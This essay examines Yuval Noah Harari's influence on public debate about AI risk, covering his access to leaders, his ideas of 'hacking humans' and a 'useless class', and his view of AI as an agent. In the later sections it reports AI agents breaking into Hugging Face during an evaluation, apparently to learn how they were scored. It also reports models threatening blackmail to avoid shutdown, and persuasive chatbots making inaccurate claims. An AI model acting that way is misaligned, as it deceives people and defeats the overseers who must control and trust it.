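# Yuval Noah Harari's influence on public debate about AI risk

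## How Harari reaches leaders, executives and the public

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian, best known for *Sapiens*, a one-volume history of the human species. Over the past decade, artificial intelligence has become his main subject. He argues that AI threatens democracy, employment and, in the long run, human control over human affairs. He is not a computer scientist, but he brings the debate an audience that includes heads of government, technology executives and the buyers of some 50 million books.

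Harari began as a historian of war. For his Oxford doctorate, completed in 2002, he studied how Renaissance soldiers described their battles in memoirs. Ian Parker (2020), in the New Yorker profile *The Really Big Picture*, traces his turn to larger subjects back to a world-history course that the Hebrew University of Jerusalem started in 2003. Harari agreed to teach it, and his lecture notes began to circulate among students outside the class. The notes became *Sapiens*, published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014.

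Harari ends *Sapiens* by suggesting that computing and biological engineering may soon redesign the human species, and his later books start from that idea. *Homo Deus* (2016) deals with the longer future, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) deals with the present, and *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks "from the Stone Age to AI". *Yuval Noah Harari*, a biography on the website of LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts his total sales at over 50 million copies in 65 languages. *Sapiens* accounts for about half of that, and most of its sales came after Harari was famous. Nellie Bowles put sales of *Sapiens* at eight million copies in a 2018 New York Times profile, and the historian Daniel Immerwahr put them at more than 25 million in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision* (2024).

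Specialists have struggled to evaluate work of this scope. Steven Gunn, who supervised Harari's doctorate, told Parker that in *Sapiens* Harari asks questions so large that nobody can say which part is wrong. Some of Harari's claims about AI are specific enough to check. In *Homo Deus* he reported that a Hong Kong venture-capital firm had appointed an algorithm named VITAL to its board in 2014. The article he cites makes clear that no such appointment took place and that the press release was meant to attract gullible news outlets. When Parker raised this, Harari seemed untroubled and answered that the larger point about AI's encroachment still held.

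### Access, uptake and effect

Harari can be influential in three ways. He has *access* if leaders hear him, *uptake* if other people repeat his terms or arguments, and *effect* if a decision or an opinion changes because of him. Access and effect need different evidence, although it is easy to infer the second from the first.

A dated record of a meeting is enough to show that Harari had access to someone, preferably a record that does not come from his own office. Evidence that the person took up his ideas would be a speech or article of their own that contains his phrase, either with credit or in wording too distinctive to be chance. Harari's effect is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that things would have gone differently without him. Testimony from the decision maker or a paper trail would help. The best evidence of an effect on public opinion would be a comparison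 between people who encountered his argument and similar people who did not.

Parker tells a story about Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, who had reportedly read *Sapiens*. The book describes industrial farming as perhaps the greatest crime in history. In 2015 Harari and Netanyahu attended the same dinner, with forty guests, but had, in Harari's words, "no real exchange at all". Itzik Yahav, Harari's husband and manager, nonetheless suggested that Netanyahu "started doing Meatless Monday" because of the book. When Netanyahu announced a commitment to fight cruelty to animals, friends encouraged Harari to take a little credit. The story does not include Netanyahu's own explanation. Harari had real but limited access to him, and the claim that *Sapiens* changed his behavior rests on Yahav's word.

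The same profile describes a clearer effect on an ordinary reader. Hannah Hrabarska, a Ukrainian news photographer who had covered the Euromaidan protests in Kyiv, told Parker that *Sapiens* had "completely changed" her life. She said it had persuaded her that it is all right to be insignificant, and she had since disengaged from politics. This is one person's account of herself, but it is the kind of evidence that can show influence. Harari presumably does not want this effect, since he tells audiences that the public should press politicians to respond to technological threats.

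### Meetings with heads of government

Harari's access to political leaders is well documented, though much of the documentation is his own. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 24 January 2018, according to openDemocracy's *The unacknowledged fictions of Yuval Harari*. Yahav had turned down an invitation for the previous year because the panels were "not good enough". He accepted for 2018 when the organisers offered the main stage, in a slot between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. Harari spoke there again in 2020, on the hacking of humans, and in 2026, on AI as an agent.

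The usual source for Harari's private meetings with leaders is his official biography. An early version, posted by the Yalta European Strategy (YES) conference in Kyiv, lists meetings with President Macron of France, Chancellor Merkel and President Frank-Walter Steinmeier of Germany, and President Mauricio Macri of Argentina, all within "the last couple of years". It also lists a 2019 public conversation with Chancellor Sebastian Kurz of Austria on the future of Europe. A later version posted by YES adds public conversations with the Dutch and Greek prime ministers, Mark Rutte and Kyriakos Mitsotakis. The Harry Walker Agency, a speakers' bureau, prints the same list almost word for word, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

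Of the three meetings that come up most often, the one with Macron is the best supported, because Parker independently mentions Harari answering questions at the Élysée Palace. Harari's conversation with Kurz took place in public, so it is unlikely to have been invented. The source for the meeting with Merkel is Harari's side, and sharing a conference programme does not show that they met, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. A list of names and years does not show what Harari told these leaders or whether any of them acted on it.

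Access to leaders does not guarantee Harari their attention. When he addressed the YES conference in September 2019, Parker noticed that senior European politicians in the front row chatted among themselves throughout. The same month, Harari shared a stage in Tel Aviv with Reuven Rivlin, then Israel's president, and told him that in two hundred years there would be no more Israelis and no *Homo sapiens*. Rivlin answered, "What a world". The event ended with a hug, but Parker thought the two had largely talked past each other.

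### Executives and the wider audience

Technology executives have been warmer. Bill Gates endorsed *Sapiens* and later reviewed *21 Lessons* for the New York Times, where he called it "fascinating". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, recommended Harari to his book club. Immerwahr recounts that when Jeff Bezos of Amazon testified to Congress by video in 2020, viewers counted six books on one shelf behind him, two of them by Harari. Barack Obama also praised *Sapiens*, comparing it on CNN in 2016 to a visit he had made to the pyramids of Giza. He was praising the sense of scale in a book mostly about the past, which is little evidence of whether he accepts any of Harari's views on AI.

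The filmed conversation with Zuckerberg in April 2019 is more informative, because both men stated a position. According to Tech Brew (2019), Zuckerberg gave a largely positive picture of social media and its algorithms. Harari replied that they were fragmenting society, moving wealth to a small technological elite and eroding independent thought. Neither seems to have changed his mind. Tech Brew concluded that the philosopher asks the tough questions but "isn't in the driver’s seat".

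Harari also reaches executives through the business press. In July 2023 *Fortune*'s newsletter for chief executives carried his warning that AI could destroy trust and with it democracy (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). In 2026 the general press covered him in several languages. The Slovenian weekly Mladina published an interview by the journalist Nicola Abé in August, and a Spanish newspaper supplement published another by her in September. Between the two, he spoke with the editor-in-chief of The Economist, and El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) relayed the conversation to readers in Chile. In October he appeared in a discussion with the Nobel-winning journalist Maria Ressa, which The Nerve published as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

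### Sapienship

Harari and Yahav founded Sapienship, the organisation behind this output, in 2019 as a "social impact company". It grew out of the office that already managed Harari's books and talks, which had a team of eight in 2018 and twelve in early 2020. By 2024 Harari employed about 15 people. Parker described the organisation as still largely "a boutique agency serving the writing and speaking interests of one client", although it had taken on some of the ambitions of a think tank. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, told Parker that he knew of no other academic or public intellectual who had done the same.

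Sapienship was a for-profit enterprise when Parker visited, and its visible sources of money were book sales and speaking fees. Yahav indicated that Harari would receive more than twice the $150,000 that Donald Trump got for a short video appearance at the YES conference in 2015. Harari and Yahav gave $1 million to the World Health Organization's solidarity fund in 2020, according to the Democracy & Culture Foundation. A sister company offers financial backing to storytellers, according to Ystudios' *Who we are*.

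Sapienship's stated mission has changed. The 2022 version, which Landl (2022) reproduced in German in *Sapienship Herausforderungen*, was to clarify the global conversation, direct attention to the most important challenges and support the search for solutions. It named three challenges: technological disruption, ecological collapse and global war. The newer home page, *Focus on our shared humanity*, has a softer aim, "to tell the story we all share" in order to promote trust and cooperation. Progress towards this would be very hard to measure, whereas the earlier mission was a plan for setting an agenda, and one could in principle check whether it worked.

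Sapienship makes much of its material for the general public. *Unstoppable Us*, a series of four illustrated books for children aged about nine to twelve, covers history from the first humans to AI. The Sapienship Lab gives teachers and parents free short lessons with quizzes, videos and group activities. An explainer for adults, "AI – The Alien Among Us", is billed as covering both the biggest dangers and realistic solutions. The company's brief on AI agents, part of its campaign against legal personhood for AI, is intended for policymakers.

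### Why executives welcome a critic

Technology companies invite Harari even though his message should be awkward for them. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told Bowles that it undermines the advertising model their products depend on. When Harari toured the Bay Area in 2018, Reed Hastings of Netflix threw him a dinner party and the leaders of X, Alphabet's secretive research division, invited him to speak. Harari was puzzled too, and said that perhaps his message did not threaten them, which worried him more. He said that elites absorb the critics they coddle and that "you can become the intellectual entertainment."

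Bowles considered several reasons for Harari's appeal in Silicon Valley. One was that the Valley had, at a certain level, lost faith in democracy, so his doubts about its future did not shock people there. Harari suspected that some admirers were drawn to him because they feared what they were doing. His way of life also appealed in a place where people compete over meditation. Hastings, who pointed out that Harari carries no phone, wrote, "We see in him who we wish we were."

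Parker's explanation is less flattering and probably better. Executives, he wrote, would rather look gravely into the distant future than rewrite their privacy policies, and Harari asked nothing of them in the present. The record from those years supports this. When asked how to respond to technological threats, Harari said, "I don’t know what the answer is." His team was wary of endorsing any petition. He described Facebook's social harms as bugs that good engineers were trying to fix. Harari and his publisher told Bowles that younger employees at X worried that their work might make society less free, while the executives generally thought their impact was positive.

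Immerwahr took the complaint further in his review of *Nexus* for The Atlantic. He compared Harari to the chatbot Silicon Valley dreams of building, one that reads whole libraries, finds the patterns and reduces the human past to a short list. The Week, in its digest of the review, quotes him on Harari's gift for writing "at the scale of the species" and his "taste for provocative simplifications". Treating AI as the next great turn in a story that began with the Stone Age flatters the people who build it by giving them world-historical importance. It also leaves out individual decisions, such as a company's choice to release a particular product in a given month. The review's subtitle raises the question of whether the alarm helps anyone avoid the danger, and a history that omits those decisions offers little help in avoiding it.

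Harari argues that no outcome is inevitable and that companies are responsible for what they release, and he has become more forceful about this. In March 2023 he wrote a New York Times op-ed with Harris and Aza Raskin, the other founder of the Center for Humane Technology, arguing that the race to dominate the market "should not set the speed" of deployment, as Fortune (2023) reported. The op-ed treats speed as something people choose, and it makes the kind of demand he had avoided three years earlier. By 2026 he was describing the executives he had once called "generally good people" as a main danger. According to the summary at the top of Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he told Abé that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. The Spanish interview, Abe's *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia* (2026),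 takes its title from his charge that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to big tech.

So the criticism fits Harari in 2018 better than in 2026, but he still makes forecasts that leave little room for anyone's choice. In the Economist conversation, he agreed with Elon Musk that money will disappear within ten years and said that AIs will take control of the financial system, according to El Mostrador.

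Harari still receives invitations from the industry despite his sharper tone. On 18 November 2026 The Humanist Review, Microsoft's magazine about AI, published *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who had earlier supplied a blurb for *Nexus*. They discussed whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. A week later a Turkish left-wing site published Kalaycı's *Harari ve Suleyman’ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi* (2026), which treats the dialogue as an example of bourgeois history-writing and monopoly capital sharing an ideology. That judgment is too quick, given what Harari had been telling newspapers about the industry two months before. But Microsoft ran the conversation in an issue on abundance and scarcity, and a company can host a discussion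 about whether people will understand the world much more easily than one about whether it should slow down.

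## Hacking humans and the useless class

In a speech at Davos in January 2020, Harari used the phrases "hacking humans" and "the useless class" to describe two ways ordinary people could lose control of their lives to AI. "Hacking humans" means that machines might gather enough information about people to steer them. "The useless class" refers to people nobody would need because machines might do their work so cheaply.

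### The hacking formula

By hacking a human, Harari means knowing a person well enough, through biology and data, to predict and manipulate what that person feels and chooses. The transcript, the World Economic Forum's *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), contains the idea as an equation:

B × C × D = AHH

Harari argued that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data can hack humans, which means understanding people better than they understand themselves. A system with that understanding could predict people's decisions, then manipulate those decisions, and eventually make decisions for them. He said the Gestapo and the KGB wanted this power but lacked the biological knowledge, computers and data.

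Harari's example was a bracelet that every North Korean might have to wear in twenty years. It would record blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity while the leader spoke on the radio. A wearer who clapped and smiled while the bracelet registered anger would be in the gulag the next day.

A milder case shows how data, computing power and biological knowledge work together. Suppose a streaming service tracks a viewer's gaze and heart rate. Twelve minutes into a political film, his eyes fix on the screen and his pulse jumps from 68 to 95. The service uses computing power to compare this data with that of a million other viewers, and biological knowledge to conclude that he is angry rather than frightened or attracted. If that conclusion is right, the service can pick the next clip to keep him angry until election day.

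Harari gives no units, so nobody can calculate with the formula, but multiplying the factors implies that a very low value for one sharply limits the result. If the service scores 0.9 out of 1 on all three factors, the product is about 0.73. If its score for biological knowledge drops to 0.05, the product falls to 0.04, whereas an average of the three scores would fall only from 0.9 to about 0.6. On Harari's formula, then, no amount of data makes up for not knowing what a racing pulse means.

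The factors probably do not multiply. A recommendation system can learn that a viewer stays longer after angry clips just by counting, without any theory of anger. Harari's own examples of authority passing to algorithms (Facebook choosing people's news, Netflix their films and Amazon their shopping) rely mostly on data about clicks and purchases.

Hacking in this sense differs from advertising, camera surveillance and computer hacking. It requires a model of each person, whereas an advertiser can show one message to a million people and accept that most will ignore it. A surveillance camera records what someone does, but the bracelet is supposed to reveal what he feels, even when his behavior doesn't show it. People also hand over much of this data willingly, often for something useful, while a computer hacker gets in without permission. Harari lists better healthcare among the benefits.

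### Can anyone read a pulse?

Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist and evolutionary biologist, criticized Harari's biology in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). During the pandemic, Harari had warned that a government able to track his temperature, blood pressure and heart rate while he watched a video could learn what makes him laugh, cry or rage. Narayanan answered that bodily measurements don't reveal an emotion without context, since an old enemy, a new lover and caffeine can all make the heart pound. She thinks more sensors would not fix this. She cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that even facial movements have no built-in emotional meaning.

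She also doubts that algorithms can predict social behavior, such as whom people will love, how well they will do in a job or whether they will commit a crime. People keep changing the surroundings that shape them, which makes their behavior hard to predict. She worries that Harari's warnings help promote these algorithms. If the public believes that machines know us better than we know ourselves, employers and police will trust scores they shouldn't. She wrote that no peer-reviewed evidence showed that the algorithms screening millions of job applicants could predict job performance.

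The first objection works well against the bracelet, which records little besides bodily signals, but less well against a phone or headset that also stores what the user was watching and whom he was talking to, which gives the machine some of the context. Narayanan's suggestion that machines may never be able to infer what a person feels is also a forecast, and she offers no more proof for it than Harari does for his.

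*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the streaming example. Twenty-four participants in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly. While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all conversations, participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

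This appears to support Harari, but the study did not isolate the effect of the person's own signals. When sensing was on, the chatbot received both the signals and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and when sensing was off it received neither. The researchers did not test a chatbot given the same instruction and a stranger's pulse, which might have done just as well. They found that the chatbot asked fewer questions when sensing was on, so a more assertive style may explain part of the result. They do not claim that it read anyone's emotions correctly.

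### Persuasion without knowing the person

Much larger experiments have tested whether chatbots can change political opinions and how much knowing about the person helps them do so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

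The average version moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one of the models a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers put a participant's starting opinion and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, trained models on such material along with details like age, gender and party, and built a system that used all of it to choose among possible replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than a point. Telling the model to pack its argument with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive. About 30% of the claims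 in the most persuasive versions were inaccurate.

These results fit Harari's formula poorly. The chatbots had no biological knowledge of anybody and hardly any personal data, so the product should have been close to zero, yet they changed minds. Worryingly, mass manipulation by AI doesn't seem to require the intimate knowledge that Harari put at the center of it. He could fairly reply that a short questionnaire is nothing like the complete medical and personal history he had in mind, and the experiments don't test that. Still, better personal data does not reliably help. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two donation experiments. Personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one of them, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

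Changing someone's vote is harder than changing their view on a policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a companion study in Nature in which roughly six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the chatbots' advantage comes from how much they say. AI beat elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, by 4.6 points, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Among participants who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

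The people in these experiments were talking to a stranger, but Harari now worries that chatbots will hack emotional attachment by becoming the friend or companion whose opinion a person cares about. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* records him calling children raised by AI the "biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history." This kind of hacking relies much less on biology than the bracelet does, since a lonely user tells the chatbot how he feels. It is also harder to dismiss, because messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, according to the 2026 study, and a nine-minute chat with a paid volunteer can't measure the effect of years of companionship.

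### The useless class

In *Homo Deus*, Harari predicted a "useless class" of people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed, because machines would do all the work they could be paid for. At Davos he explained that he meant useless to the economic and political system, not to their friends and family. He considers this kind of uselessness worse than exploitation, because exploiters need the people they exploit.

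The idea of a "useless class" contains three claims: that jobs will vanish, that retraining will fail, and that people without economic value will lose political power. The claims need different evidence, and the first could be true without the other two.

The best measure of what AI can do unaided is the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% less than a year later, and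 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026.

That rise should disturb anyone who called the useless class science fiction in 2020. But 41.3% is the share of projects, not the share of freelancers who have lost their work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labor, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear. A client still has to write the brief and find out which deliverables are bad. Cheaper animation may also lead more firms to order animations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the same Claude model and five others on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

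Employment records from 2025 show smaller and patchier changes. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked chatbot use to Danish administrative records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll data and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers held steady. If AI caused that decline, it is affecting new entrants to some professions before established workers. Both studies predate the models that raised the index from 2.5% to 41.3%, so they are weak evidence about future effects on employment.

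Harari supports the second claim with the example of a fifty-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle and would have to become a software engineer or a yoga teacher. The example is loaded, because a displaced driver can look for work much closer to what he already knows. Coding is also now among the things AI does best, and the Center for AI Safety lists it among work that would take a person hours and current models minutes. A driver who retrained as a software engineer in 2020 might have moved into a job more exposed to AI. That supports Harari's broader argument that people would have to reinvent themselves repeatedly as the new jobs disappeared in turn, but it doesn't establish that most of them will fail. Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* reports that the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards does not expect a permanent idle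 class, though she considers the balance between jobs lost and jobs created deeply uncertain.

The third claim is the most original and has the least evidence. Harari argues in *Homo Deus* that states valued the masses when they needed them as soldiers and workers, and may stop once they don't. Retired people are an imperfect counterexample. Most do no paid work and politicians still court them, but they earned their claims in an economy that needed them, and they vote in states that still depend on taxing workers. Governments that live on oil money are a closer comparison. Several are barely accountable to their citizens, which fits Harari's fear, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. So the outcome probably depends on the institutions a country has when the work disappears, which AI benchmarks don't measure. Edwards's worry about the weak American safety net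 is consistent with this.

### Who repeated the phrases

Business and the press have most clearly taken up the phrase "hacking humans". *Hacking Humans*, an article by the Liechtenstein wealth manager Kaiser Partner, retells the Davos argument and credits Harari. The World Economic Forum used a variant of the phrase in the headline *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans* (2020), for a discussion between Harari and Ren Zhengfei, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei.

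Harari's influence is less evident among officials. According to Current Affairs, the managing director of the International Monetary Fund asked him whether doctors would one day depend on a universal basic income. In asking, the director took the possibility of a useless class seriously, but did not adopt Harari's term or his answer.

Hostile readers have spread the same phrases with the meaning reversed. Clips of Harari circulate online as proof that the World Economic Forum plans to control people or discard them. Part of the confusion began with ordinary headlines. On the day of the 2020 speech, the technology site The Sociable ran *Hackable humans can become godlike or fall to digital dictators* (2020), which presented his warnings as "insights from the World Economic Forum." The site had treated an earlier Davos talk the same way in *How to hack a human 101*. A reader who sees only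 the headline could reasonably think that an organization of the rich and powerful has announced its view of humanity.

The transcript alone refutes the conspiracy reading. In it, Harari says that everyone, elites included, has an interest in preventing digital dictatorships, and he calls for global rules to stop an AI arms race. The World Economic Forum's note beneath the text says the views are the author's alone. *How to survive the 21st century with Yuval Noah Harari* (2020), the Forum's video page, describes the talk as a call to address these dangers "before it is too late."

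Much of the distortion of Harari's views comes from small changes in wording. *Hackable humans*, an alarmed post by ope1 on the newsletter platform Substack, quotes him as saying that "Automation will create a useless class" and remarks on how casually he speaks. In the Forum's version, the line is a question about whether automation could create such a class, and Harari says only that technology "might" disrupt society in this way.

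Still, Harari's style makes such mistakes easy. He tells the audience that humans are hackable animals and adds, "That's what we are." He says only much later in the speech that he is describing possibilities and that technology is never deterministic, so a short clip will leave this out. Narayanan, who has no sympathy for the Forum, complains of the same habit in *Homo Deus*, where Harari attributes to others the belief that organisms are merely data processors, then asserts that this belief has already conquered most of the scientific establishment.

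## AI as an agent and an alien intelligence

Harari's most ambitious argument about AI is that it could take over human institutions without robots, violence or consciousness, because those institutions run on words. He set it out in The Economist in April 2023, in an essay that the Israeli site Ynet republished as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He expanded it in *Nexus* and gave a short version at Davos in January 2026. The argument runs as follows:

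1. Banks, courts, churches and states consist largely of words: contracts, laws, scriptures and the stories that lead people to trust them.
2. AI now handles words better than most people do.
3. AI can make decisions by itself.
4. Therefore AI can take over these institutions from within.

More than 90% of money is digital information rather than banknotes, and Harari says in the essay that money has value only because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it. In the prologue to *Nexus*, he traces all human power to cooperation between large numbers of people. Strangers cooperate when they share a story or a set of rules, so anything that writes the stories and rules has some control over the source of power.

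In a 2023 talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari said AI could be dangerous without the feelings and body that science fiction usually assumes it would need, since it can "get humans to pull the trigger". In a talk at the Milan Leadership Forum, published in October 2026, he answered the common argument that AI cannot be truly powerful because, left alone in a jungle, it would have no way to dig up metal or make robot soldiers. As the consultant Mark Neely summarized Harari's answer in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat* (2026), a banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by moving documents through the financial system. In a bureaucracy, things get done through paperwork rather than physical strength, and Harari calls AI a "native bureaucrat" because it can keep track of far more documents than any human professional.

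### The knife, the immigrant and the alien

At Davos, Harari explained the word "agent" by comparing AI to a knife. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript on Digital Watch. In the July 2026 El País interview *AI could be a great manipulative psychopath*, he gave a more realistic example, an AI weapon on a drone that could decide which of two buildings to hit.

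Harari used to distinguish less sharply between tools and agents. In September 2023 he told the CogX festival in London that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. A year later, in the Noema magazine interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said that AI is not a tool at all. The earlier wording is probably better, because people use AI systems for their own purposes and the systems also make choices that their users did not foresee.

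Harari also asked the Davos audience to think of AIs as immigrants who arrive by the million, at the speed of light and without visas. He said they would bring benefits, including AI doctors and teachers, but would also take jobs, change the local culture and stay loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most likely in the United States or China. He was not sure that these common complaints about immigrants were true of all human immigrants, but said they would "definitely be true of the AI immigrants."

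Later in the session he compared AIs to mercenaries, using the medieval story of the British king Vortigern, who hires Anglo-Saxon fighters against the Picts and Scots. The fighters notice that the country is rich and weak and take it for themselves. Harari said that leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, but do not think of the same risk when they bring in AI to fight their wars.

Harari's comparisons of AI to an immigrant and to a mercenary are inconsistent about who controls it. The immigrant is loyal to a company in California, so a government could respond by regulating the company or building its own AI. Neither step would help against a mercenary who seizes the kingdom for himself, since the government's own AI might rebel too. Harari moves between the two comparisons without saying which outcome he thinks more likely.

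Harari told Noema that he reads "AI" as "alien intelligence" because these systems process information in a fundamentally different way from humans. A human loan officer is an agent too, but an applicant can guess what would worry the officer. If software rejects the loan because of a pattern across thousands of variables, the applicant can't guess the reason and the bank manager may not know it either. Harari expects finance as a whole to become this hard for people to understand. In an interview with The Economist in August 2026, which ИноСМИ translated into Russian as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he compared people in that future to cows, whose lives depend on cheque books and shares that they cannot understand.

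The label "alien" only partly fits today's chatbots. They are so fluent because they learned from human writing, and Harari wrote in his essay that AI will probably imitate its human models at first. "Alien" also suggests an invader with a single purpose. At CogX he spoke of an alien species coming from California, but he told Noema to expect millions or billions of separate agents, and rival companies will build many of them.

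### Do the premises hold?

One objection is that institutions rest on enforcement as well as words. A court judgment is a text, but bailiffs can enforce it against someone who ignores it. The interviewer in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* raises a political version of this objection, the right-wing populist view that cooperation is a polite fiction and that power really governs human affairs. Harari's reply at Davos was that armies depend on words too. Engineers make weapons and soldiers use them, but convincing thousands of strangers to fight together takes an ideology or a religion. He made the same point to Noema about the atom bomb, saying that nuclear physicists in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union have taken their orders from experts in theology or ideology.

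This reply shows that using force requires words, but Harari's conclusion also requires that words alone be enough to command it. Soldiers also obey because of pay, punishment and the friends beside them. An AI that gives orders through an institution depends on people to carry them out, and those people could stop doing so.

The example of the physicists also complicates another of Harari's arguments. In October 2026 he told a London audience that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans," he said, according to The Nerve. But on his own account of history, people who understand physics routinely obey people who don't. He could answer that the ideologues are better at storytelling, which is the skill that matters for control, and that AI will surpass them at it. He could also say that the gap between a physicist and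 a politician is tiny compared with the gap he expects between AI and humans. Both answers are reasonable, but the first makes control depend on a particular skill, and the second relies on a forecast.

The claim that AI handles words better than most people has more support than it did in 2023. The persuasion experiments described earlier provide evidence for it in short political conversations. But skill with words does not by itself confer authority. The best lawyer in a country cannot issue a judgment unless the state makes her a judge. At Davos, Harari asked what happens to Judaism, which grants authority to those who learn the words in its books, when the greatest expert on those books is an AI. Bar-Ilan University in Israel has run a searchable database of rabbinic rulings for decades, and no one has given it a rabbi's authority. An AI can interpret as well as search, so it might attract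 followers that a database never could, but a community would still have to accept its rulings.

Harari thinks people are already shifting their trust to algorithms. In the August interview, he said that many people who distrust editors get their news from algorithmic feeds, and that some cryptocurrency buyers trust code because they distrust bankers. These examples explain how skill could lead to authority better than anything in the original essay. But people who scroll through a feed may not have decided to trust it, since it may just be the easiest thing to open.

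"Deciding by itself" can mean choosing a goal or only choosing how to reach it. A navigation app chooses the route, but the driver has chosen the destination. Most of Harari's everyday examples, such as AIs that approve loans or screen job applicants, resemble the app, because a bank or an employer has set the goal. An incident in July 2026 made it harder to believe that AI only carries out orders. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly, it appears, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

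Still, Harari goes too far when he says that AI agents have been shown to acquire "the will to survive". In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. After learning that an executive planned to shut them down, some models threatened to reveal his affair. But an AI may resist shutdown merely because it cannot finish its task once it is off. The threat to the executive is the same whether or not the AI has a will to survive, but the remedy may differ.

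Neely makes a narrower argument that does not depend on what an AI wants. Once an organization connects a system's outputs to decisions, money and permissions, the system has institutional power, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. A board should therefore ask which decisions the system can trigger without human approval, and who can contest the result. This is more useful to a company than Harari's knife metaphor, although it assumes that the system stays within its permissions.

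### Responsibility and regulation

Describing AI as an agent could also give companies an excuse, because they could blame the system for harm their products cause. In *Nexus*, Harari treats Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar as an early case of non-human decisions, because algorithms chose which posts to spread. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the magazine Philosophy Now, adds that platforms engineer these algorithms to promote "engagement" in order to maximize advertising revenue. Facebook therefore set the goal its algorithms served when they chose posts.

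Harari does not want to excuse AI companies. In the August interview he said it was irresponsible to describe AI development as inevitable, and he mocked Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, for talking as though he could do nothing about what his own AI company builds. In law, employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even though employees make their own decisions. Calling AI an agent therefore need not excuse anyone, unless the law allows the AI to be held liable instead. This is one reason legal personhood matters so much to Harari.

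Harari's proposed remedies have also drawn criticism for the power they would give the state. Writing for Econlib in May 2023, the economist Pierre Lemieux found Harari's essay in The Economist more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare", but rejected its call for a regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that would make companies prove their AI is safe before release. Lemieux argued that a state that controls AI is more likely to turn it on disobedient citizens than to protect them from it. The objection has much less force against the first rule Harari suggests in the essay, that an AI must disclose that it is an AI, because that rule would give the state little new power.

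### Harari and the AI safety researchers

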